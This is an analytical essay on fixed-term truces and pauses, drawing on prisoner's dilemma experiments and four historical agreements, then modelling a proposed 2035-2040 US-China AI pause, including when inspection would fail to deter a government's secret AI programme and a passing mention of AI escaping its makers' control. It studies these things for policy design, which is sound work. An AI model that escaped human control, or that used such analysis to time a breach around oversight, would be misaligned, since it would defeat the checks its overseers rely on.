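For each version, it is possible to calculate how confident a player must be that the other will use grim trigger before cooperating is a better bet than always defecting. Count the extra benefit of one round of mutual cooperation over mutual defection as 1. Let g be the one-time gain from defecting on a cooperator, ℓ the one-time loss from being the cooperator, and H the number of rounds. The confidence needed is

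ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |
| Mild temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Strong temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Strong temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |

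The two middle versions differ in length but require the same confidence in the other player, and players began them with similar levels of cooperation. This counts against the common view that long games are more cooperative because people can't reason back from the end through so many rounds. Long games seem to increase cooperation mainly because players can gain more from it, while the loss from trusting the wrong player stays the same.

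Almost nobody cooperated in the final round of any version. Even in the most cooperative version, among pairs that got past round one without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also used a learning model to simulate a thousand games. In these simulations, first-round cooperation in the most cooperative version declined slowly but could stay above 80%, while cooperation in the other three versions soon fell below 10%.

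In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their opponents to do. The answers were generally accurate, and players expected cooperation to develop differently in games with a fixed end than in games without one. People who defect late therefore seem to be responding to a realistic forecast of what the other side will do.

### Why the unravelling can stop

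Mao and colleagues recruited people online and brought them back for twenty consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played about 375 ten-round games each, more than ten times as many as in the earlier studies.

The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. About 60% of the players had learned to defect in the last few rounds, typically around round eight. The other 40% almost never defected first, although they earned noticeably less than the others from the second day onward. Across all rounds, the cooperation rate stayed above 84%.

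The players who refused to defect first also gave everyone else a reason to keep cooperating, because anyone who defected in round three would often have lost several profitable rounds with a willing partner. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, when fewer than about 10% of players refused to defect first, the others defected earlier and earlier until cooperation ended in the first round. When 40% refused, cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games.

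Conditions in this experiment favoured cooperation. The temptation to defect was mild, and players could have worked out that they were repeatedly meeting the same people, which some gave as a reason to cooperate. Still, the results fit the theory of Kreps and colleagues well, except that committed players actually existed and were far more common than the theory requires.

### Fixed, random and unknown endings

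If people cooperate less because they know which round is the last, hiding that round should help. But an open-ended game may also last longer, and length alone can raise cooperation. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two effects by comparing games with fixed and random endings that had the same expected length.

His 390 subjects were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after every round to determine whether the game continued. In one condition the chance of continuing was three in four, which gives an average of four rounds. The corresponding games in the other sessions lasted exactly four rounds. After three games of practice, 46% of players cooperated in the first round under the random ending and 35% under the fixed one. In the fourth round, 35% cooperated under the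 random ending and 11% under the fixed one. The 11% was about the same as the rate in one-round games.

The known end thus lowered cooperation from the start, even though both groups could expect games of the same length. The gap widened with practice, as overall cooperation fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth with the fixed ending and rose unevenly from 40% to 46% with the random one.

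A random ending doesn't guarantee cooperation, however. The chance of another round has to be high enough to offset the temptation to defect. Dal Bó tested two sets of payoffs with an even chance of another round, and mutual cooperation was an equilibrium under only one of them. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds under that set and in 3% under the other.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found weaker effects. They divided 80 students into pairs and assigned ten pairs to each of four endings. Some pairs knew that the game would last 22 rounds. Others knew only that it would last at least 22. For the other two groups, the chance of the game continuing after round 22 was one in six or five in six. Cooperation over the first 22 rounds was 42% with the known ending, 51% with the unknown ending, and 60% and 61% with the two random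 endings. None of these differences was statistically significant.

With ten pairs per ending, only a very large difference in cooperation between endings would have been statistically significant. Even among the pairs with a known end, one cooperated in every round and another made only one cooperative choice in total. But cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds when players knew which round was the last, and it showed no comparable drop under the other endings.

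Each pair also played only one game. In the 2012 published version of *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction affects them much. That would explain most of the disagreement with Dal Bó, whose subjects had practised. Engle-Warnick and Slonim found a similar pattern in experiments on trust. According to *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, their subjects were about equally trusting in early rounds under both kinds of ending, but less trusting in later rounds when the end was fixed.

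How quickly players can respond also matters. Friedman and Oprea studied games in continuous time, where players could change their choice at any moment, and concluded that backward induction loses its force when reactions are quick. A player who defects before the other side then gains little, because the advantage is brief.

### From the laboratory to rival powers

Laboratory players defect late because their partners have few rounds left in which to punish them. This is closest to the head-start motive. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the preventive motive, because both players in a pair have the same payoffs and neither grows weaker during the game. In the thirty-year example, Alta's steady decline made breaking the pause most attractive at the beginning, when laboratory players are most cooperative. The evidence that people usually cooperate until the last few rounds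 is therefore not a reason to expect a declining party to do the same.

Laboratory players also learn from dozens or hundreds of games, and most of the unravelling comes from that experience. A long reflection would probably happen only once, so its parties would lack that experience, like the pairs in Normann and Wallace's experiment, whose cooperation dropped only at the very end. But governments employ people to think through situations that have never occurred. In a pause lasting decades, those people could rehearse the ending many times, and their analysis might lead them to the early defection that students learn through practice.

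A more serious difference is that nobody in these experiments can be destroyed. With the payoffs in the first table, the only cooperator loses 2 points, as much as each player gains from a round of mutual cooperation. By the formula above, a player in a ten-round game needs to be only 11% confident in the other side to risk cooperating. If that loss were a hundred times as large, the player would need to be 93% confident. If the gain from a single defection also grew to match nine rounds of cooperation, no level of confidence would be enough.

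The same difference weakens the hopeful result from Mao and colleagues. In that study, the committed cooperators lost a few points to other players and came back the next day to cooperate again. A power that lost its share of the stars to a surprise launch might have nothing left to cooperate with. Alta would also face a single rival, not a crowd in which 40% are trustworthy. It would have to judge that rival's commitment from conduct that a calculating rival could imitate.

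Players in the laboratory also see every defection as soon as the round is over. In a pause, the closest equivalent to a round is the *response window*, the time a party has to discover and answer a secret breach before it becomes decisive. If Alta and Bora can reliably detect and answer a breach within a year, a thirty-year pause is like a game of thirty rounds. With the mild payoffs above, each side then needs only about 3% confidence in the other. If detection takes ten years, there are only three rounds, and each side needs 50% confidence. Faster inspection therefore helps much as a longer game would, without postponing the restart.

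Finally, experimental subjects collect their money and go home, whereas Alta and Bora would still have to deal with each other after the restart. Either could answer a late breach by cutting off trade or refusing later agreements. The restart is a true last round only if a power that has launched its ships is beyond its rival's reach.

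## What happened as fixed-term truces and treaties neared their end

Some governments have had to wait for a treaty to expire while a rival grew stronger. Four agreements whose end dates everyone knew years ahead give some idea of how governments behave in that position: a truce between Spain and the Dutch Republic, Sudan's 2005 peace agreement, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and the New START arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

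### Spain and the Dutch Republic, 1609 to 1621

In 1608, after some forty years of war, Spain and the Dutch Republic tried to agree on a permanent peace. They failed, mainly because of disputes over religion and colonial trade, and in April 1609 they signed a twelve-year truce that left most of these disputes open. King Philip III of Spain disliked the terms but had run out of money for the war.

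The Dutch did much better out of the truce than Spain did, and Spain's ministers knew that Spain was the declining party. *A Conflict of Empires* (Israel, 1977) describes how Dutch ships came to dominate the trade that brought Baltic grain, copper and naval stores to Spain and Italy. Much of the silver that left Spain went to Holland, where it paid for more ships. The Dutch also took a growing share of the Asian spice trade from Portugal, which the Spanish king then ruled, and built up the only standing army in Europe that was comparable to Spain's.

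By 1618 four royal councils in Madrid were debating what to do when the truce ran out. Officials on all four generally thought it had been ruinous. Some wanted war and advised the king to seek a renewal only for the sake of appearances. Others, who knew the state of the treasury better, wanted a new truce on different terms. Almost all preferred war to another truce on the old terms. One official, Georges de Henin, was almost alone in arguing that Spain should avoid war at all costs and put its own affairs in order. The most influential minister of the day dismissed him as well-meaning but confused.

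Spain set three conditions for renewal. The Dutch would have to let their Catholics worship freely, reopen the river Scheldt so that trade could return to Antwerp, and withdraw from the East and West Indies. Israel reads these conditions as an attempt to reverse everything that had shifted since 1609. They had no chance of success because the largest sacrifices would have fallen on the merchants of Holland, who had the most to lose from a war. The merchants backed Prince Maurice and the Dutch war party because the boom was ending whether they gave in or not.

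Spain had plenty of warning before the truce expired in April 1621. A Dutch squadron had appeared off Peru and Mexico in 1615, which infuriated Madrid, and by 1620 Spanish officials in Brussels knew that the Dutch would set up a company to trade and fight in the Americas. When the truce expired, Spain ordered Dutch ships out of its ports in Europe and North Africa and banned Dutch goods. The viceroy of Valencia expelled 41 ships within five days. The Spanish army did nothing for months because it lacked cash, and then besieged the Dutch-held town of Jülich. The war lasted until 1648.

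Spain's ministers had an almost purely preventive motive for breaking the truce, yet Spain kept it to the last day. One reason was poverty, since a government that couldn't pay its army in 1621 could hardly have attacked in 1618. Another was that the truce had only three years left in 1618, so Spain could soon leave it lawfully. When decline is steady, a party has little to gain by breaking an agreement that is about to end anyway.

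Other explanations account for some of what happened. Philip III died a few days before the truce expired, but his son followed the same policy, so the change of king explains little. The change on the Dutch side mattered more. In 1618 Maurice overthrew Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, who had negotiated the truce, and this ended any willingness Holland still had to stay out of the Americas. Religion came first on Spain's list of conditions, but Israel thinks it mattered least of the three. The historian Peter Brightwell puts more weight on Spain's determination to keep its empire whole. Israel says this view neglects much of the economic reasoning in the councils' papers.

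### Sudan, 2005 to 2011

On 9 January 2005 the Sudanese government and the Sudan People's Liberation Movement, which controlled the south, signed a peace agreement that ended more than two decades of civil war. It set up a six-year interim period, near the end of which southerners would vote on independence. In January 2011 they voted overwhelmingly to leave, and South Sudan became a state when the interim period ended on 9 July that year.

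Khartoum was militarily much stronger than the south, but the end of the agreement would weaken its hold over the region. Lewis explains in *Skirting the Law* (2009) that the agreement restricted new weapons inside a ceasefire zone that covered the whole of the south. A joint board had to approve supplies by consensus, which in theory gave Khartoum a veto over the southern army's rearmament. The south had no such veto over northern forces stationed outside the zone. After independence, Khartoum could no longer use the agreement to object to southern purchases.

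Neither side waited for that before arming. Between 2005 and 2008, Russia reported sending Khartoum 24 attack helicopters, and Belarus reported sending 11 combat aircraft. The southern government bought arms from Ukraine, shipped through the Kenyan port of Mombasa. Lewis found the northern build-up far larger and more sophisticated than the southern one. By late 2009, according to Small Arms Survey's *Supply and demand* (2009), the head of the southern army put the chance of another war at 50%.

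The most dangerous dispute was over Abyei, a border territory with an oil field. The peace agreement had promised it a separate vote on whether to join the south, but the parties never agreed on who could take part, and the vote didn't happen. Small Arms Survey's *The Crisis in Abyei* (2011) describes the following months. Clashes in February and March 2011 killed 154 people. Satellite images showed what looked like northern tanks just outside the territory, and UN observers confirmed that both sides were reinforcing. Meanwhile the two governments kept meeting and promising to withdraw. On 6 May the southern leadership published a draft constitution that placed Abyei inside the new state.

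On 19 May, southern-aligned forces fired on a northern convoy travelling under UN escort. The next day, 50 days before the interim period was due to end, the north attacked with aircraft, artillery and tanks. At the UN Security Council's *6542nd meeting* (2011), the head of UN peacekeeping reported that northern forces controlled the area down to the river Kiir by 22 May and that more than 40,000 people had fled.

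Southern leaders called the assault an act of war and then said they would not respond militarily. Small Arms Survey attributed this restraint to timing. The south was weeks away from independence, and fighting back might have given Khartoum an excuse to declare the agreement void and refuse to recognise the new state. The approaching end had made a limited breach less risky, because the party that stood to gain most from reaching the last day would tolerate a lot to get there. Bora could face the same choice. If it expected 80 of the 100 points within a few months, it might let Alta take five of them early with little protest.

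The end date also helped Khartoum get rid of the monitors. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a three-month extension of the peacekeeping mission to give the parties time to settle the remaining issues. The southern government was willing to discuss it, but Sudan refused. Its representative told the Security Council that 9 July was a landmark date that everyone must respect.

Khartoum blamed the attack on the shooting of 19 May. The Associated Press (2011) reported that an ambush by southern soldiers set off the invasion. A reporter for the Pulitzer Center could not establish what had happened because the south admitted an incident but denied any planned ambush, and the UN gave few details. Small Arms Survey thought an errant soldier had probably started the shooting, but that the north had planned its assault well beforehand, as months of troop movements suggested. The quarrel was also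 older than the deadline. Fighting had destroyed much of Abyei town in 2008, and Khartoum had since rejected an international ruling on the territory's borders. These facts explain why the two sides were fighting over Abyei better than they explain why the north took all of it in May 2011.

Of the four agreements, this one best supports the head-start motive. Both armies were moving into Abyei, each accused the other of doing so, and whoever held the territory on 9 July would have the advantage of possession in negotiations. A northern minister said that the troops would leave once there was no "vacuum" for the southern army to fill. Khartoum's seizure of Abyei was also partly preventive, because its legal and military position towards the south was about to get worse. But the seizure didn't settle the dispute. Small Arms Survey's September update of *The Crisis in Abyei* (2011) describes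 two independent states still claiming the territory, while Ethiopian peacekeepers deployed and the northern army argued about when it had to leave.

### The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 to 2025

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The limits were to expire in stages. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation, gives 18 October 2025 as "termination day", when the UN Security Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear file. Before then, any participant could trigger a procedure called snapback, which would restore the old sanctions 30 days after the participant gave notice unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

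Termination day would leave Iran in a better position. The Security Council would drop the matter, and the other parties would lose their easiest means of punishing a breach. They could not easily recover it later, because Russia or China could veto any new sanctions.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, more than seven years early. President Trump's many objections to it included the dates on which its limits would expire. The withdrawal seems to fit the calculation's prediction that a party expecting a long decline will break early, but a change of government explains it at least as well, because Trump had campaigned against the whole deal. Iran then began to abandon its own commitments, starting in 2019 according to a statement by Britain, France and Germany reproduced in the German Mission to the UN's *Stakeout of the E3 ahead of the UN Security Council Closed Consultations*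 (2025). In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran.

By that summer, the right to end the deal was one of the few parts of it that still worked. In July the three European governments offered to extend that right for a limited period, to leave more time for talks. Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, reports that they wanted Iran to be more open about its nuclear programme in return, and that the two sides could not agree. In a letter quoted in Ynet's *France, Germany, UK threaten snapback sanctions if Iran avoids nuclear talks*, the Europeans had given Iran until the end of August to reach a diplomatic solution or accept the extension.

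France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. According to their letter to the United Nations (2025), the Security Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted on 19 September, and the process was complete on 28 September, 20 days before the power to restore them expired on 18 October. Because the process took 30 days, the three countries had to start it by about 18 September, a month before the official deadline.

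Britain, France and Germany justified their 2025 move to restore UN sanctions on Iran by citing Iran's breaches and its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran's foreign minister, with his Russian and Chinese counterparts, called the move "politically destructive", as Iran International reported. The breaches were a good reason to restore sanctions, but they had gone on for six years by then, so the approaching deadline explains the timing much better. TRT World's *Britain, France and Germany move to trigger UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) cites the three governments' statement that they had decided to act before they lost the ability to do so in mid-October.

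This is the clearest case of a preventive motive that became decisive as an end date approached. It resembles the example in which Alta keeps its 50 points for twenty-five years and then loses most of them quickly. Snapback was worth about as much in August 2025 as it had been the year before, and would be worth nothing after 18 October, so the Europeans could wait until the last weeks with little loss but would have lost a great deal by waiting past that date. The head-start motive played no visible part, because nobody could take away their right to use snapback by moving first. Unlike Alta, which would have to break its agreement, the Europeans used a procedure that the deal provided.

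### New START, 2011 to 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. From then on, both knew the limits would lapse on 5 February 2026 unless they negotiated a new agreement. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, which ruled out inspections, but said it would respect the limits.

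In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington did not take up the offer. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reports that the Americans wanted a better agreement that included China. The treaty expired on schedule. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor. When the six months were up, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

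Little has changed since. In a July interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the lapse on American readiness to use a "breakaway" nuclear capability (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time once they did (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen, where they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to another Sputnik article (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). This statement of principle does not limit the American or Russian arsenal.

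It is hard to identify a declining party here. The Russian envoy's complaint suggests that Moscow feared the United States could expand its forces faster, which would give Russia a reason to ask for more time. The United States was interested in including China, which suggests it was concerned about a country that the treaty did not limit. An agreement between two parties can thus lose its value to one of them because of an outsider's growth, a possibility that the story of Alta and Bora leaves out.

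New START supports neither motive. The war in Ukraine and general distrust account for the 2023 suspension, and neither side withdrew before the treaty expired. The stakes at expiry were also unusually low, because both countries already had enough weapons to destroy each other, and a government that added warheads a month before its rival would gain no permanent advantage. Ten months is too short to tell whether an arms race will follow.

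### What the last day would take away

The timing in these cases seems to depend on what the declining party would lose on the last day. Spain believed that the truce itself was weakening it, so it expected relief when the truce expired and could wait until then. The Europeans would lose snapback on termination day, and Khartoum would face a sovereign neighbour with its own claim to Abyei. The Europeans and Khartoum both acted about seven weeks before the end.

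Alta is more like Khartoum and the Europeans than like Spain, because the restart would make its losses permanent. Spain's patience is therefore weak evidence that a fixed end date would keep a long reflection safe. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and each outcome had other causes, but a designer can still check whether the end date would release the weaker party from a losing arrangement or make its losses final.

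In all four cases, someone also proposed more time. Spain wanted a new truce on changed terms, the UN wanted to stay longer in Sudan, the Europeans offered to extend snapback, and Russia offered another year of warhead limits. Every proposal failed because it needed the consent of a government that preferred the existing deadline or found the conditions too demanding. The possibility of an extension offers little protection if the party that benefits from the ending can block the extension.

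Part of the difficulty came from questions the original negotiators left open, hoping that the interval would produce an answer. The truce left the Indies unsettled, and Sudan's agreement left Abyei to a vote whose electorate it did not clearly define. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed a range of arms and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan denounced in time to end it on the first date its terms allowed. None set criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly dealt with a state that wanted to leave before then. Finke also expects that parties confident of an expiry would use the remaining time to prepare for it, as both Sudanese armies did.

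### The case for fixed terms

These four agreements attract attention because their endings caused trouble. Agreements that end quietly, or that the parties replace with new ones, leave much less of a record. A typical example is a series of four agreements, now remembered by hardly anyone, under which the United States sold surplus farm goods to Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. The parties changed the quantities and the list of products each time.

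The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied how common fixed terms are, using a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty collection. Most had a limited duration. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) gives the share as over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. The Twelve Years' Truce and Abyei are therefore too few to judge fixed terms by, since this sample alone contains well over a hundred other cases.

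Koremenos (2005) argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that limited terms give governments insurance against uncertainty. Governments cannot foresee how prices, technology or politics will change the value of an agreement, and they may refuse to sign if they could be stuck with a bad one. With a limited term, the most a party can lose is a few years on poor terms. Koremenos therefore predicted that states would choose limited terms more often when the future is harder to predict and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are more burdensome. Her sample fitted these predictions. To avoid circular results, one group of researchers classified the problems that the states faced and another classified the treaties' provisions.

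In 1962 coffee-exporting countries wanted to keep prices up by giving each country a quota, but they disagreed about the shares. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. Koremenos (2019) recounts in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that they solved the problem by making the agreement temporary and renegotiating it when it ran out. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that period Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos also thinks it likely that the United States, which joined to keep Latin American economies from collapsing during the Cold War, would have refused an agreement of indefinite length.

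Brazil was declining and the African exporters were rising, yet the cooperation lasted for decades. The repeated expiry dates helped because each one let the parties adjust the bargain by a few points, so Brazil never faced a single date on which it would lose everything it had left. In Powell's theory, this kind of gradual adjustment keeps a slow shift in power from causing a war.

The same reasoning supports the agreements that ended badly. Spain and the Dutch had already failed to agree on a permanent peace, so without the twelve-year truce they would probably have kept fighting. Under Sudan's agreement, the referendum and southern independence took place on schedule, and the head of UN peacekeeping told the Security Council that the agreement's security arrangements had prevented fighting many times. Similarly, a power might promise to stay out of space for thirty years even if it would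 never promise to stay out permanently.

Koremenos tested which agreements states choose to make temporary, which is little evidence of how the parties behave in the last year. The most important difference between coffee quotas and star systems here is that the exporters shared out the benefits every year, and a country that did badly in one agreement could ask for more in the next. The division of the stars might allow neither. A series of short pauses would give Alta and Bora regular chances to revise their agreement, which a single thirty-year term would not. But those revisions would help Alta only if they gave it something it could keep after the restart. Otherwise Alta would grow a little weaker with each renewal and still face the same final division.

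## Keeping a pause with a planned restart intact: the proposed AI pause of 2035 to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group recommends rather than predicts this year-by-year scenario, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The delay is far shorter than a long reflection and is mainly meant to give researchers time to make AI safe. But two rivals would keep the pause together, both expecting it to end, so they would face many of the same problems as Alta and Bora.

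The economist Gan (2026) summarises the timetable in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They stop making frontier AI more capable in 2035, when it matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. In the early 2030s companies would train better AI under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. After the halt, billions of expert-level AIs, confined to guarded data centres, would work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what people intend it to want.

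### What the year 2040 stands for

Gan treats the pause as lasting five years. Alexander describes 2040 as a guess about when people will be very certain that their AIs are aligned. They would then give the AIs the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments kept control of ordinary policy. Building superintelligence would require even stronger assurance. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

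Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, also report that the pause may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. So 2040 is the expected date for meeting a safety condition, not a deadline. Richard Ngo, who helped criticise the scenario before publication, suggested removing all the dates so that readers wouldn't fixate on 2040. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses to the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, disagreed because he thought this kind of story needs dates.

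Plan A sets no date for the restart, but Washington and Beijing could predict it by following the alignment research and estimating when it would succeed. They could also work out how strong each would be by then. A country that expected to be much weaker could therefore have a preventive motive.

### Why the pause is not longer

Alexander's main worry about a longer pause is that the agreement would collapse. He cites the START treaties, which lapsed after about thirty years, and the Iran deal as precedents. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 7%, which adds up to 29% over five years and 75% over twenty.

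Cheating also gets easier the longer a pause lasts. Alexander reports the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until someone could train dangerous AI on the equipment in an ordinary university laboratory. Inspectors would then have little hope of finding every breach. If so, rival powers would need some way other than counting chips to detect or prevent breaches during a long reflection that lasted centuries.

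Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also happen during a pause, and aligned AI might help prevent them. Alexander thinks these dangers would outweigh the benefit of further safety research after decades rather than centuries.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that length is a poor measure of what a pause achieves. Five years of research on AI close to the dangerous level, with much help from AI, might reduce the risk more than ten years of studying much weaker systems. It puts the chance of a great future at 95% after a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. Kokotajlo is less optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report that he sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

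### Unequal growth during the pause

AI at the level of top experts would make economies grow very fast, though not necessarily at the same rate. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy has grown about nine times as much as China's. If the two started equal, China's share of their combined output would fall from 50% to about 25% after five years and 10% after ten. This decline is much steeper than Alta's and would give a country a strong preventive motive near the beginning.

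Plan A would limit AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries would also cap growth at one doubling a year, using tradable permits for *compute*, the computing power that AI needs. This cap is the kind of bargain over the sources of power that Chadefaux studied.

A shared cap keeps two countries level only if both can reach it. If one doubles its economy every year and the other grows by 60% a year, the slower one falls behind as quickly as China does in Alexander's example, even if neither breaks a rule. Selling unused permits could help the slower country if it got something in return that preserved its position.

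The plan is also meant to change the balance of power. Kokotajlo wants companies in other countries to catch up with the frontier, and Alexander expects China to like the deal partly because China is losing the race. The United States would therefore be the declining party in AI, and by the earlier calculation it would be most tempted to leave while its lead was still large. Kokotajlo answers that the leader is in danger from its own AI, which could escape its makers' control or let one faction take over the country. If the American government accepted this, it would value each year of the pause highly, which would offset some of its loss. Otherwise, it would see the pause as giving away its lead.

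### How long a secret breach would take

Even a country satisfied with its share might cheat if the other side couldn't respond in time. Gan models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first provide 81% of its progress.

Suppose the leader stops and the follower continues. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down, and catching up takes twelve months instead of six. If its own research ran at a constant speed, the time would be

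T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the initial gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. In the full model the follower's research speeds up as its AI improves and its compute grows.

If both countries obey the pause, the gap between their best systems doesn't change. But Gan assumes that their total compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret programme that begins after one year therefore starts with the same AI as one launched on the first day, but with twice the research capacity. It needs 8.61 months to catch up instead of 12, and a programme that begins after two years needs 5.74 months.

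The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. An inspector who compared only the two countries' best AI systems would see no change while this window halved. A rule requiring inspectors to detect any breach within ten months would work at the start of the pause but would be too slow by the first anniversary, because a follower that broke the pause then would overtake the leader in less than ten months.

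### What it costs to deter a breach

Gan assigns values to four outcomes to find out how much inspection the two sides need. Each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at another 4, and the two split those 4 points equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

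| Outcome for one country | Value before inspection costs |
|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like those in the experiments, with inspectors added. If the inspectors discover a breach in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. The threat to restart is believable here because racing is worth 1.0 to a country that discovers a breach, while continuing to wait is worth only 0.6.

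A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the inspectors catch it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile once they have about a 32% chance of doing so. If they make m discoveries a month on average when there is something to find, and the window is w months long, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−mw). The condition for deterrence is then

m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

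With a twelve-month window, m, the monthly rate at which inspectors discover a secret programme, has to be about 0.032. At that rate, they would take 31 months on average to find one, but the risk of early discovery would be enough to deter parties from starting. Halving the window doubles the rate inspectors need.

Each country must also be willing to pay for the inspections. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of m. Each country gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

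| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries needed per month | Value of pausing after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay for enough inspection. By month 24, the inspectors could still deter a breach, but the pause would be worth less than the 1.0 each country gets from racing.

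These figures assume that the leader can restart the moment it learns of a breach. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation fails after month 10.9. Doubling the cost of inspection makes cooperation impossible from the first day, while halving it lets the inspectors deter a breach through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause.

The parties can also make the pause more valuable. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking compliance. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay for more inspection, so the agreement stays workable until month 25.5.

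### When the restart comes before the breach succeeds

The limit of 31.8 months comes from the calendar. At that point, 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain, and a secret programme needs 4.2 months to catch up. A follower that starts any later will still be behind when the leader resumes work, even if nobody discovers the breach. The condition for the leader to keep its lead is

the shorter of (time to detect and respond) and (time left in the pause) < time needed to catch up

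Gan's main example suggests that the danger doesn't always peak at the end. Inspection protects the first 18.9 months of the pause and the approaching restart protects the last 4.2, which leaves the 13 months between exposed. With the same numbers, a pause of about 25 months would have no exposed period, because the restart would be close enough to deter a breach by the time inspection became too expensive.

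Laboratory players defect in the last round because they collect the gain at once, and Sudan's army could occupy Abyei in two days. A secret AI programme, by contrast, takes months to overtake a rival, so one started too near the end of the pause has no chance of success. Anyone setting an end date would therefore need to know how long each kind of breach takes to bring its gain. If Alta could claim the best star systems within a week of launching, the approaching restart would give Bora almost no protection.

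Longer pauses also have shorter safe periods at the end, because compute has more time to grow. In a version of the model with slower AI progress, Gan extends the pause to six years, and only about the last 0.6 months are safe. A five-year pause like Plan A's would probably also have a very short safe period, unless the parties slowed the growth of compute.

The restart gives this protection only if it happens on time. Suppose the follower starts a secret programme two months before an announced restart and needs three months to catch up. The programme fails if the leader resumes work on schedule, but a six-week postponement would let it succeed if nobody notices the breach. Plan A sets no binding date, so a potential cheat could hope that the alignment research would overrun.

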